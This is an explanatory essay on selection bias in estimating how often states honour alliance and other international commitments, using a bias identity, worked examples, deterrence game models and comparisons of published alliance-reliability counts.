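# Estimating the Reliability of International Commitments from Selectively Observed Honouring

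## What it means to estimate whether a promise will be kept

States promise each other to defend an ally, to hold a currency within a band, or to stop testing a weapon. Some of these promises bind only if a particular event occurs. Members of a mutual defence treaty, for example, do not have to send troops until someone attacks one of them, and in most defence alliances since 1945 this has never happened. AI companies' promises to withhold a model if it turns out to be dangerous are conditional in the same way. We have to estimate how reliable such promises are from the few cases in which the event occurred, and there is little reason to think these are a random sample.

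Military alliances have the longest record, and the published figures for them disagree widely. Two statistical studies from the 1980s found that allies honoured their alliances in only 27% and 23% of cases, according to Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, went back to what the treaties required and arrived at 74.5%. Later counts fall in between: 50% for Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, and about two thirds for Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*

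Much of the spread comes from definitions. Many treaties cover only disputes with certain states or in certain regions, and many do not oblige anyone to fight, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking a promise. Leeds and colleagues got their higher figure largely by taking this into account. But better definitions do not solve a second problem. *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (Smith, 1996) points out that an observer can see whether a state honours an alliance only when a war breaks out, and that the expected behaviour of allies helps determine whether one does. Even a perfectly coded count of wars would therefore not show how the untested allies would have behaved.

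### Terms

A **commitment** is a stated promise by a state or company to act, or refrain from acting, in a specified way. The **trigger** is the event that makes a conditional commitment binding; in alliance treaties its name is the *casus foederis*. Triggers can be narrow. Under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), a Cold War defence pact, the United States accepted defence obligations only against communist aggression. When Pakistan, a fellow member, went to war with India in 1971, the SEATO trigger had not occurred, and the United States could stay out without breaking that treaty. (It had a separate bilateral agreement with Pakistan from 1959, which Storm reads as a commitment to Pakistan's defence in the same war. One war can be a test of one promise and irrelevant to another between the same two states.)

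A **test** is an occasion when the trigger has occurred and the party must keep or break its commitment. The term in the alliance literature is "alliance performance opportunity."

**Underlying reliability** is the probability that a party would keep its commitment if it were tested, whether or not it ever is. Nobody observes this directly. The **observed honouring rate** is the share of tested commitments that the parties kept. Anyone can compute it from a list of tests and outcomes, but drawing up the list takes judgement. For example, one war can trigger several alliances at once, and researchers usually count each as a separate case. Chiba and colleagues report estimates both by alliance and by individual ally, and they trace the low rate for multilateral alliances after 1945 to a few closely related cases.

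Commitments also differ in when they bind:

- A **standing commitment** binds continuously from the day a party makes it. A non-aggression pact is an example.
- A **dated commitment** is a promise to do something by a fixed date, such as destroying a stockpile by a given year. Every signatory faces the test when the date arrives.
- A **conditional commitment** binds only if its trigger occurs. A defence pact is the standard case.

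What a researcher can learn depends on the type of commitment. A dated commitment leaves no untested signatories. A standing commitment is in a sense tested every day, although the temptation to break it varies considerably between days and between parties. Conditional commitments are the hardest to assess, because the trigger may never come and because a party that expects to default can cancel or rewrite its promise first. Such a **withdrawal before the test** removes the commitment from the record without adding a broken promise. Published rates sometimes mix the types. The 74.5% rate, for example, covers defence and offence pacts together with non-aggression pacts.

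### Three quantities under one name

The question "How reliable are alliances?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from using an estimate that answers one to answer another.

One quantity to estimate is the average underlying reliability of all promises in force, including those that nobody ever tests. This is the relevant figure for someone judging alliances as an institution or deciding whether a type of treaty is worth signing.

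Another quantity is the honouring rate among tested commitments, those whose trigger has occurred. A historian who wants to know what share of allies turned up in the wars that did happen can use this rate. It is a mistake, however, to apply it to alliances that stayed at peace, and the early studies made that mistake easy. Leeds and colleagues summarise the apparent lesson of those studies as that leaders should expect partners to join them in war only about 25% of the time, which turns a rate among tested alliances into advice for any leader with an ally.

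The remaining quantity is the chance that one named party will keep its word next time. This chance is specific to one government, one promise and one set of circumstances, and can differ greatly from either average. It also changes over time, so a government that would have kept a promise in the year it signed may not keep it twenty years later. Long argues in *A Winning Proposition?* that decisions to honour or violate an alliance depend on changes after signing, and examines in particular whether a state's past performance in war affects its allies' willingness to come to its aid.

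An observed rate can be a poor forecast for a particular party, as the American record shows. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, Storm identifies five tests of American defence commitments between 1945 and 2003. The data contain no American commitment coded as fulfilled, which, taken literally, makes the United States an entirely unreliable ally. But two of the tests come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, in which the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. None of the five resembles an attack by another state on a NATO member, which is the case most people asking about American reliability have in mind.

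### The size of the error

The gap between the rate among tested commitments and the average over all of them has an exact expression. Give each commitment two numbers: *q*, its underlying reliability, and *t*, the probability that a test comes during the period under study. Let E stand for the average over all commitments, tested or not. The expected number of tests per commitment is then E[*t*], and the expected number of tests that end with the promise kept is E[*qt*]. When there are many commitments, the observed honouring rate settles at the ratio of the two. (In a small sample it scatters around roughly that value.)

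The covariance of *q* and *t*, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is by definition E[*qt*] − E[*q*]E[*t*]. Dividing by E[*t*] gives the bias identity:

$$\frac{E[qt]}{E[t]} - E[q] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,t)}{E[t]}$$

The left side is the observed rate minus the true average. If less reliable commitments are more likely to be tested, the covariance is negative and the observed rate is too low. The observed rate is too high if more reliable commitments are more likely to be tested.

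Survey statisticians know this result well, because people who do not answer questionnaires pose the same problem as alliances that are never tested by war. In their version, *q* is the quantity the survey measures and *t* is a person's propensity to respond. Flygare and Hedlin, in *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias*, credit the expression to work by Bethlehem from 1988 and 2009 and note that nonresponse makes the covariance hard to estimate. It is at least as hard to estimate for alliances, because computing it requires the reliability of the untested commitments, and a researcher who knew that would not need the correction.

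The identity is still useful for determining when the error matters. The covariance equals the correlation between *q* and *t* multiplied by their standard deviations, so the error vanishes if all commitments are equally reliable, if all are equally likely to be tested, or if reliability and testing are uncorrelated. Dated commitments automatically meet the second condition because every signatory has *t* = 1. The observed rate therefore estimates the signatories' average reliability without this particular bias.

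Rare tests allow large errors, because when tests are rare on average, a few commitments can face them many times more often than the rest. Rarity does not cause error by itself. If wars became half as common for every alliance, the covariance and E[*t*] would both halve and the bias would not change. The possibility of large errors matters for the modern record, because Storm calculates that only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced at least one test by Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's criteria, compared with 53% of those active between 1816 and 1944.

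Giving each commitment a single *q* is a simplification, because the same ally may be dependable in one year and distracted or divided in another. If an attacker waits for a bad year, selection operates within a single alliance as well as between alliances. The identity still holds if the unit becomes the alliance in a given year, with its own *q* and *t*, but this requires more data.

### A hundred alliances

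Suppose there are 100 alliances. Eighty are strong, with a reliability of 0.9. Potential attackers mostly leave these alone, so each has a 0.1 chance of being tested. The other twenty are weak, with a reliability of 0.3 and a 0.6 chance of being tested. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Alliances | Reliability *q* | Chance of a test *t* | Expected tests | Expected tests kept |
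|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Weak | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 12 | 3.6 |
| All | 100 | 0.78 (average) | 0.20 (average) | 20 | 10.8 |

The true average reliability is (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 100, or 78%. The expected observed rate is 10.8 / 20, or 54%. The whole difference arises because weak alliances make up a fifth of the population but three fifths of the tests.

The identity gives the same result. E[*qt*] is 0.108 and E[*q*]E[*t*] is 0.78 × 0.20 = 0.156, so the covariance is −0.048. Dividing by 0.20 gives −0.24, the gap of 24 percentage points.

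The example also shows how much the right estimate depends on what the analyst knows. For an alliance picked at random, the estimate should be 78%. If the analyst learns only that a test of this alliance has just begun, the estimate should fall to 54%, because a test is evidence that the alliance is weak. For an alliance that got through the period untested, it should rise to 84%, since about 72 strong and 8 weak alliances remain in that group. If the analyst knows which kind of alliance it is, the estimate should be 90% for a strong one and 30% for a weak one.

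A longer record would not correct this error if the extra cases were selected in the same way. With 20 tests, the conventional 95% margin of error around 54% is about 22 points either way, so an analyst would report a range of about 32% to 76%, which nearly includes the true 78%. With a hundred times as many cases (10,000 alliances and 2,000 tests), the margin shrinks to about 2 points. The analyst would then confidently report 52% to 56%, but the estimate would still be 24 points too low. The survey-methods text *Unit non-response* makes the same point about questionnaires, that nonresponse bias does not disappear as the sample grows.

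Some ways of collecting more cases make the estimate worse. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase the bias of some survey estimates. Something similar could happen if a researcher lowered the threshold for what counts as a conflict and the additional tests fell mainly on weak alliances. If the weak alliances' chance of a test rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the strong alliances' chance stays at 0.1, the expected number of tests grows from 20 to 26, but the observed honouring rate drops from 54% to 48%.

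If every alliance were tested many times, a researcher could work out a separate honouring rate for each and then average the rates, giving strong and weak alliances their proper weight. Real records don't contain that many tests of every alliance. Storm finds that after 1945 only a small share of alliances were tested, and that these were more likely to face several tests than the alliances tested in the earlier period.

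### Where selection enters

The example assumed that weak alliances face more tests. In practice, selection can enter at four points between when a promise is drafted and when it appears in a dataset.

- **Signing.** Parties join mainly the agreements they already expect to keep, a process that goes by the name of **screening**.
- **Challenge.** A **challenger**, meaning a state that decides whether to threaten or attack a member of an alliance, has reason to prefer targets whose allies look unlikely to help.
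- **Escalation.** A member that doubts its ally may give way in a dispute before it becomes a war, so that the ally never has to choose.
- **Recording.** Researchers can count only what their definitions and sources let in, and a dataset restricted to wars between states omits the one occasion on which NATO has activated its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The bias identity compares tested commitments with all the commitments that parties signed, so it leaves out screening. Because of screening, the 78% is an average over the promises states chose to make, which may be a good deal safer than the promises somebody might now urge them to make.

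Challenge and escalation both affect *t*, and they can do so in opposite directions. Johnson and Wolford (2022), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argue from a formal model that the same signs of unreliability that provoke a dispute also encourage the threatened state to make concessions instead of risking war. In the example of the hundred alliances, suppose that 0.6 is only the weak alliances' chance of being challenged, and that their members concede in five challenges out of six while members of strong alliances never concede. Each weak alliance then has a 0.1 chance of reaching a war, the same as a strong one, and the observed rate matches the true rate of 78%. If members of weak alliances always concede, only strong alliances enter the record, and the observed rate is 90%, which is 12 points too high.

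## Game-theoretic models of which commitments get tested

Whether the members of a weak alliance give way in a dispute, or resist and then find that nobody is coming, depends largely on what they know about their ally. Game theorists study this by writing a crisis down as a sequence of moves. They give each party a payoff for every possible ending and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party would gain by departing alone. For a defence pact the full sequence has four moves:

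1. Two states decide whether to sign. Each has a fair idea of how much it cares about the other's survival, but can only guess how much the other cares. Neither knows how its interests will look in twenty years. Screening takes place here.
2. A challenger decides whether to threaten one of them. It can observe treaties, armies and past behaviour, but it has to estimate whether the ally would fight. Alliances that look strong tend to drop out of the sample here.
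3. The target concedes or resists. By now it has learned that the challenger was willing to make a threat, and it may know more about its ally than the challenger does. If it concedes, there is no test.
4. The ally fights or stays out. It knows its own costs and can see how serious the attack is. Only this move produces a promise kept or broken in war.

The probability of a test, *t* in the bias identity, is therefore the probability that a dispute arises multiplied by the probability that it escalates to war.

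### Who signs

Three models from the 1990s imply that most alliances should be reliable. In James Morrow's 1994 model, as Long summarises it, outsiders are unsure whether two states would come to each other's aid, and states with common interests form alliances to signal that they would. The signal is credible because alliances are expensive in peacetime, and a state with little intention of fighting has less reason to pay for something like NATO's integrated forces.

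Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways of making a signal costly. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front for something such as a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands by creating **audience costs**, the punishment that voters or other domestic audiences will impose if the leaders later fail to follow through. Suppose a government must decide whether to fight for an ally. It values saving the ally at *w*, would lose *f* by fighting, and would suffer punishment *a* at home if it defaulted. It fights if *w* − *f* > −*a*. Money it spent years earlier does not affect this choice, because that money is gone either way. Both kinds of signal can sort states by how much they already cared, but only tied hands also make a given state more likely to fight than it was before it promised. In the equilibria of Fearon's game, leaders do not bluff with either kind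 of signal.

Anyone using the record of existing alliances to judge a proposed one needs to know whether signing made governments more willing to fight or whether willing governments were more likely to sign. A reluctant government that signs under pressure does not become more willing to fight because the treaty was expensive, but it may if breaking the treaty would make it lose an election.

Alastair Smith's 1995 model links the signing of alliances to what happens afterwards. State A considers attacking state B, which is allied with state C. C's expected reliability affects both whether A attacks and whether B retaliates. States form only the alliances that benefit them, so almost all alliances should be reliable, yet about a quarter fail when their terms come into effect. According to Long, Smith attributes this to sampling bias, in which A attacks the alliances it considers unreliable,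 so these are overrepresented in the record.

This explanation is numerically plausible. Suppose 95% of alliances are certain to hold and 5% are certain to fail. For a quarter of the tested alliances to fail, an unreliable alliance must be about 6.3 times as likely to be tested as a reliable one. This ratio is large, but close to the sixfold difference in the example of the hundred alliances. For half of the tested alliances to fail, the ratio must be 19.

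If challengers knew exactly which allies would stay out, and attacked only those allies' partners, every tested alliance would fail. But published honouring rates are 50% or 74.5%, so challengers often misjudge the ally or attack even though they expect it to fight.

States can also form unreliable alliances. According to Long, Leeds argued in 2003 that some states bluff when they sign because they expect to lose little by violating the agreement, while others sign sincerely and then change. Rivals can see many of these changes, so sincere but outdated promises may attract challenges too. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) question the premise of the signalling models, arguing that states write formal alliances when they have trouble keeping informal agreements, so a treaty is a sign of doubtful commitment. States also sign with partners with poor records, which *International reputation and alliance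 portfolios* seeks to explain. Screening probably raises the average reliability of signed promises (some scholars think democracies screen especially carefully), but it leaves enough variation for challengers to act on.

### When a challenger attacks

Smith's explanation depends on the challenger preferring to test alliances whose reliability is in doubt. A short derivation shows when the challenger has this preference. It simplifies the crisis game in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay 2013) and adds an ally that may not honour its commitment.

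Let *v* be the value of the stakes to the challenger and *c* its cost of fighting. Its chance of winning is *p*₀ if the ally stays out and *p*₁, which is lower, if the ally fights. The challenger thinks the ally will fight with probability *b*. Leaving things alone gains it nothing. If it attacks and the target resists, its expected gain is

$$v\,[\,b\,p_1 + (1-b)\,p_0\,] - c$$

The challenger attacks if this is positive, which rearranges to

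$$b < b^{*} = \frac{p_0 - c/v}{p_0 - p_1}$$

The numerator is the attacker's chance of beating an unaided target minus the chance it needs to break even. The denominator is how much the ally's arrival reduces the attacker's chance of winning.

With *p*₀ = 0.7, *p*₁ = 0.3 and a war that costs 40% of the value of the stakes, the threshold *b*\* is 0.75. A challenger that knew the reliability of each of the hundred alliances would attack the weak ones (0.3) and leave the strong ones (0.9) alone, as Smith suggests. If the war costs only 25% of the stakes, the threshold rises to 1.125. No probability is that high, so the challenger attacks even an alliance it is sure will hold. If the war costs more than 70% of the stakes, the challenger attacks nobody.

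Reliability therefore affects who gets attacked only when the stakes are neither too high nor too low relative to the cost of war. A challenger that would fight the target and its ally together does not choose targets by the ally's reliability, so the commitments it tests are a fair sample in this respect. The bias should be worst among more opportunistic challengers, who attack only if the ally is likely to stay out of the war.

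Threats are more attractive when the target might concede. If the target concedes with probability *s*, a threat is worth *sv* plus (1 − *s*) times the expected gain from war. In the example, war against a strong alliance would lose the challenger 6% of the value of the stakes on average, but a 10% chance of concession is enough to make the threat worthwhile. So an alliance can deter by making its members more willing to resist, as well as by improving their odds in battle. This is the main result of Benson and colleagues, who treat an alliance as insurance that provides aid if there is a war. Insurance makes the target less cautious, a problem known as moral hazard, but challengers anticipate this and may hold back. In their model, however, allies always send the promised aid.

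### How beliefs before a crisis select the crises

The derivation takes the challenger's belief as given and ends with the challenger's decision to attack. Real crises go through several rounds of threats, and parties can drop out at each one. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between a challenger and a defender. The challenger threatens or accepts the status quo, the defender mobilises or does nothing, the challenger decides whether to act on its threat, and the defender decides whether to fight. In the cases the paper uses as evidence, the defender has issued a threat on behalf of a smaller state, the protégé.

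Each side knows its own value for war but only the range of the other's. The defender's value for war is equally likely to be anywhere between −*k* and 0, and losing the issue is worth −*a* to it. The challenger therefore initially estimates a probability of *a*/*k* that the defender would rather fight than concede. Mobilising raises that probability, because a defender that mobilises and then backs down incurs an audience cost *r* in addition to losing the issue, and because mobilisation improves its value for war by *m*. If every defender mobilised, the proportion willing to fight would be (*a* + *r* + *m*)/*k*, up to a maximum of 1. With *a* = 0.3, *r* = 0.2, *m* = 0.1 and *k* = 1, that proportion doubles from 30% to 60%. In equilibrium, the defenders that mobilise are also those that were more willing to fight beforehand.

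Challengers sort themselves in a similar way. When the defender seems likely to fight, opportunists who are unwilling to go to war tend not to make threats, because they would probably meet resistance and incur their own audience cost for retreating. The challengers that do threaten such defenders are mostly those willing to go to war. When the defender seems likely to give in, opportunists make threats too, and many retreat if the defender mobilises after all.

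The same fact can therefore have opposite effects before and during a crisis. General deterrence means preventing an initial threat, and immediate deterrence means getting a challenger that has already made one to back down. A visible alliance should help general deterrence. But a challenger that makes a threat despite the alliance is probably determined, so immediate deterrence should be less likely to work. Information that comes out only during the crisis doesn't reverse its effect in this way, because the challenger could not have taken it into account beforehand.

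Fearon tested this on 58 crises since 1885 that the political scientists Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In each, a defender had answered a threat against a protégé with a threat of its own. In 24, the challenger pressed on, and the defender had to fight or back down. When a good indicator of the defender's interest is higher, the defender should be more likely to fight in those 24 cases, and its threat should be less likely to succeed across all 58.

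| Known before the crisis | Correlation with defender fighting (24 crises) | Correlation with defender's threat succeeding (58 crises) |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance with the protégé | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Defender close to the protégé | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Share of defender's trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Share of protégé's arms supply | −0.20 | 0.14 |

The sign flips for three of the four indicators, and the trade correlation falls to about zero. The raw correlations are weak evidence on their own. To be significant at the usual 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 with 24 cases and about 0.26 with 58, so neither alliance correlation is significant. But in a regression that included other factors, Fearon found that allied defenders' threats were significantly less likely to succeed. He had no good explanation for why more arms transfers would go with less fighting. His regression also assumes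 that each factor either always raises or always lowers the probability of success, and Signorino and Tarar (2006) show that many factors do not behave this way in a strategic model of deterrence.

These crises could make alliances appear to undermine deterrence even if alliances strengthen it, because the challengers that an alliance scared off never appear in the data. The sample also omits defenders that quietly abandoned their protégés at the start, since Huth and Russett included a crisis only if the defender made a counterthreat. In Fearon's game those are the least willing defenders, so the remaining ones look more dependable than defenders in general.

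### Powerful states get tested at the margins

Challengers can select by issue as well as by ally. If a defender is militarily strong, a challenger will hesitate to contest anything the defender plainly cares about, and will probe where the defender's interest is in doubt. In the 20 crises in which a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, the major power's threat worked 18 times. The defender's threat worked in 16 of the other 38 crises. (Fearon's text gives the second figure as 16 of 34, but 58 less 20 is 38, and his test statistic matches 38.) The mainstream explanation is that the weaker side backed down because it was weaker. Fearon finds this implausible, because the minor powers would have had to overlook their weakness when they made their threats and recognise it only a few weeks later.

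Crises involving nuclear-armed defenders follow a similar pattern. After 1945, threats by nuclear-armed defenders worked in 12 of 15 cases and those by other defenders in 2 of 9. The defender shared a border with its protégé in only one of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with five of the other nine. Fearon interprets this as a sign that challengers avoided nuclear powers' central interests and challenged peripheral ones. The numbers are small, and nuclear powers differ from other states in many ways, but the pattern fits the American record described earlier, in which the tested commitments were very different from the defence of Western Europe. A great power's observed honouring rate may therefore largely reflect the commitments it cares about least.

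A crisis in which both sides stood up to each other is evidence that they disagree about something both consider worth a risk, so Fearon expects deterrent threats to fail more often between states that have faced each other before. If he is right, repeated tests of one alliance by the same rival would be a poor guide to how that alliance would do against a new rival.

### An argument about 58 cases

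The same selection may explain a dispute about how often deterrence works. Huth and Russett counted 34 successes in their 58 crises. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed most of the same cases and accepted only ten as genuine cases of deterrence, at most two of them successes. They excluded cases in which they found too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender seriously meant to resist.

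Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, argues that this is roughly what we should expect. Removing the less serious cases removes the opportunists, who are the easiest challengers to turn back. In the remaining cases, threats are more credible and fail more often. He adds that credibility does not cause the failure. In any one crisis, a more credible threat should still work better, all else equal.

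But Lebow and Stein's recoding is not a clean test of this. Huth and Russett objected that nobody had set rules for judging intentions independently of the known outcome. A historian who knows that a challenger backed down may be more likely to conclude that it was never serious, which would produce the same pattern without any strategic selection.

Fearon's comparison of two German decisions is useful because it draws on evidence of what leaders believed at the time. In the 1903 dispute over Venezuela's debts, German diplomats had made inquiries in Washington and expected no American resistance. When the United States concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although historians still doubt that Roosevelt would have gone to war. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, apparently put the chance of Russia fighting for Serbia at about even and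 supported Austria anyway. Russia's mobilisation then convinced Berlin that Russia would fight, but it did not stop the war. British intervention had seemed less likely, and a British warning did lead Bethmann to urge restraint on Vienna, but it came too late to have any effect.

Two cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how common either pattern is. But 1914 is hard to reconcile with the claim that challengers attack only where they expect the ally to stay out. Germany and Austria accepted an even chance of Russian intervention, and Russia intervened. Crises like this add honoured commitments to the record.

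### When the target also doubts its ally

Fearon's game gives the protégé no move, although it is an important party in his cases. Johnson and Wolford let the protégé, the target of the challenge, make a decision, and this changes what happens to unreliable alliances. They were responding to a common worry that defence pacts prevent some disputes but, by promising help, encourage the target to escalate those that break out anyway. They point out that this worry depends on assuming that only the challenger considers whether the ally is reliable.

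They assume that challengers start disputes with targets whose allies look unreliable, and that targets know at least as much as challengers about their own allies. The signs of unreliability that attract a challenger should therefore also make the target more cautious, because a target that expects its ally to abandon it is likely to do worse in a war.

The condition derived above for the challenger has a counterpart for the target. Assume for simplicity that the target values the stakes at *v* as well, that it loses all of them if it concedes, and that war would cost it *c*ₜ. It resists if its estimate *b*ₜ that the ally will fight satisfies

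$$b_T > \frac{p_0 - 1 + c_T/v}{p_0 - p_1}$$

With the same chances of winning as before and a war that costs the target half the value of the stakes, the threshold is 0.5. If both sides have the same estimate of the ally, alliances above 0.75 face no challenge and those below 0.5 concede. Only those in between get to war. So the alliances with the worst allies can be missing from the war record along with those that have the best. (The numbers are invented, and a game with only two choices exaggerates. In the middle band both sides would do better by splitting the stakes than by fighting, and real crises often end in a compromise. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which covers 1895 to 1985, counts compromise as a separate outcome for this reason.)

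Johnson and Wolford tested their argument with data on states from 1816 to 2000. Their unit is the directed dyad-year, which pairs one possible challenger with one possible target in one year, so France threatening Germany and Germany threatening France count separately. They modelled the start and escalation of disputes together. Nobody can measure an ally's reliability directly, so they used changes in the ally's military capabilities, which everyone can see. An ally that has become much stronger or weaker may value the alliance less than it did when it signed. Leeds had already found that such changes, in either direction, were among the strongest predictors of violation in wartime.

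Both predictions held. Members of alliances that looked unreliable by this measure were more likely to become targets of disputes, and their disputes were the least likely to escalate.

The measure is sensible but leaves some doubt. A weaker ally is less useful in a war even if it keeps its promise, so a target might concede because its ally is weak and not because it expects betrayal. Counting increases in strength as well as decreases helps with this, because an ally that has grown stronger should be more useful if it comes. A more basic limitation for estimating bias is that everyone can see a change in military strength. The test therefore covers cases where challenger and target share the same information, and we can learn little from it about cases where one knows something the other doesn't.

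### How the bias changes sign

The same hundred alliances can illustrate how the two effects combine. Disputes still arise with probability 0.1 for strong alliances and 0.6 for weak ones, but now half of the strong alliances' disputes escalate to war, compared with one in twenty of the weak alliances'.

| | Alliances | Reliability | Chance of a dispute | Chance it escalates | Expected wars | Expected promises kept |
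|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Weak | 20 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| All | 100 | 0.78 (average) | 0.20 (average) | 0.23 (per dispute) | 4.6 | 3.78 |

The observed rate is 3.78 / 4.6, or about 82%, which is above the true average of 78%. Weak alliances account for 60% of the disputes but only 13% of the wars. Alliances would therefore look less reliable than they are to a researcher who studied disputes, and more reliable than they are to one who studied wars.

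As in the earlier example, the bias disappears if strong alliances' disputes are six times as likely to escalate as weak alliances'. In the table they are ten times as likely, so the observed rate is too high. If they were only three times as likely, the observed rate would be 70%, which is too low. The error can also be larger downward than upward. The observed rate can be at most 12 points too high, as already calculated for the case in which weak alliances never reach a war. If only weak alliances reached a war, the observed rate would be 30%, which is 48 points too low.

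What decides the sign in this example is who can tell a strong alliance from a weak one. Suppose a challenger that can't tell them apart starts disputes with both at the average rate of 0.2, and a target that can't tell lets half of its disputes escalate. The observed rate is then as follows:

| | Target can tell | Target cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger can tell | 82% | 54% |
| Challenger cannot tell | 89% | 78% |

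Smith's sampling argument works best in the top right cell, where the challenger has spotted an unreliable ally and the target has not. Johnson and Wolford's premise that targets know at least as much as challengers excludes that cell. It usually seems a fair premise, since allies consult each other in private and share plans. If the target has private doubts that the challenger doesn't know about, the result is in the bottom left, and the record flatters alliances the most. But a challenger can sometimes learn more than the target, for instance by asking the ally directly, as Germany did in Washington before the Venezuelan crisis. (The answer it inferred turned out to be wrong.)

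For the bias to be upward, a target that knows its ally is unreliable must also have something it is willing to concede. If the challenger wants to abolish the target as an independent state, giving way may be no better than fighting alone. The target then resists whatever it thinks of its ally, weak alliances are as likely to reach war as strong ones, and the observed rate moves back towards 54%. Austria's leaders expected Serbia to resist in 1914 for this reason, because they thought it would rather fight than compromise its sovereignty. Targets can concede more easily in disputes over a border district or a debt, so a record made up mostly of such disputes is more likely to be biased upward.

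## Counts of alliances honoured and broken in war

Since 1980, researchers have produced at least seven counts of how often allies kept their promises in war, and the results range from 23% to about 75% depending on who compiled the record. Models alone cannot show whether the record of past wars makes alliances look more or less dependable than they are.

The recent counts follow roughly the same procedure. A researcher takes a list of wars and finds every participant that belonged to an alliance at the time. For each alliance, the researcher decides whether the war met the treaty's terms and so counts as a test, and if it does, whether the ally kept its promise.

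The two earliest counts, both from 1980, are Alan Sabrosky's, which covers 1816 to 1965, and Randolph Siverson and Joel King's, which covers 1815 to 1965. According to Storm, both examined whether states joined their allies in war, without separating treaties that required this from treaties that didn't. Storm's text gives Sabrosky's result as 27%, but a footnote gives 20%. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) used detailed data on alliance commitments to study why some allies default.

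| Count | Period | Unit | What makes a test | What counts as honouring | Honoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Alliance in a war | An ally is at war | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Siverson and King | 1815–1965 | Alliance in a war | An ally is at war | Joining the ally's war | 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Alliance in a war | A war meets the treaty's terms | Fighting or staying neutral, as promised | 74.5% |
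| Leeds | 1816–1944 | Commitment in a war | A war meets the treaty's terms | Acting as promised | About 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all pacts | 1816–2003 | Alliance in a war | A war between states, with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, meets the treaty's terms | Acting as promised; fighting means 1,000 troops or 100 battle deaths | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts | 1816–2003 | Alliance in a war | The same kind of war | Fighting alongside the ally, with the same minimum | 41.18% |
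| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Alliance and ally, separately | A war invokes the alliance | Several definitions, compared | About two thirds |

### Reading the treaty

The rise from about 25% to about 75% came mostly from a change in which cases researchers counted. In a hypothetical set of twelve cases, a state with a treaty partner went to war. Four of the partners had signed defence pacts that covered the war, and three of them fought. Five had signed defence pacts against a different enemy, and three had promised only to consult. None of these eight fought. A researcher who asks whether partners joined the war gets 3 out of 12, or 25%. A researcher who reads the treaties counts only the four cases in which the partner had promised to fight, and gets 3 out of 4, or 75%.

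Leeds and colleagues counted a commitment as honoured if the ally fought alongside its partner as promised, stayed neutral as promised, or fought alongside its partner after promising only neutrality. They counted it as violated if the ally fought against its partner or failed to send help that a defence or offence pact required. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann adopted these rules.

The rules are reasonable, but they average together promises that differ greatly in how hard they are to keep. A state can keep a neutrality pact by doing nothing. If four partners with neutrality pacts were added to the invented cases and all stayed out of the war, the rate would rise from 3 out of 4 to 7 out of 8, or 88%, though nobody had become more willing to fight. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures show a similar gap, with a rate of 50% for all pacts and 41.18% for defence pacts. The lower rate is the better guide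 to whether an ally will send troops.

Careful drafting probably also accounts for some of the 74.5%. A government that doubts it would fight a particular enemy can exclude that enemy from the treaty. If it later stays out of a war against that enemy, it breaks no promise, and the researcher rightly leaves the case out. The rate therefore describes promises from which governments had already removed some of the parts they expected to break.

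Reading the treaties also shows which state's commitment was being tested. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data contain ten cases from 1945 to 2003 in which a defence alliance that included the United States faced a war. Storm checked the treaty obligations and excluded five of these cases. In three, the data list the United States as the only member under attack, so only the other members were obliged to help. The fourth involved a 1945 agreement with Britain and the Soviet Union, under which only the Soviet Union had promised to act. The fifth was the SEATO case of 1971, in which the event that would have triggered the obligation had not occurred.

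The excluded cases include the American defence of South Korea in the Korean War. The United States sent an army, but the data contain no test of an alliance between the two states. The war appears instead as a test of whether Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines supported the United States. The largest American defence of another country in the period is therefore not counted in the American honouring rate.

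### Counting alliances or counting allies

When a war triggers a pact with many members, a researcher can record one outcome for the whole pact or one for each ally that owed help. This choice can greatly raise or lower the measured rate of honouring.

Suppose nine allies owe help to a tenth, and each independently has a 90% chance of sending it. The expected rate of honouring is 90% counted by ally. Counted by pact, it is 0.9⁹, or 39%, if a pact is honoured only when all nine send help. Large pacts then look much less reliable than bilateral ones even though their members are equally dependable. Counting by pact can also give the higher rate. If two bilateral pacts are honoured and none of the twenty allies in a 21-member pact sends help, the rate is 2 out of 3 by pact but 2 out of 22, or 9%, by ally.

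Berkemeier and Fuhrmann code each pact as a whole, and a single absent member seems to be enough for them to code it as broken. They code the pact between Egypt, Iraq and Jordan as broken in the Six Day War of 1967, although Jordan fought. They also code ANZUS, the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, as broken in the Korean War. A later version of the war data lists New Zealand as a participant, and Storm points out that this change means the pact should count as honoured under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules.

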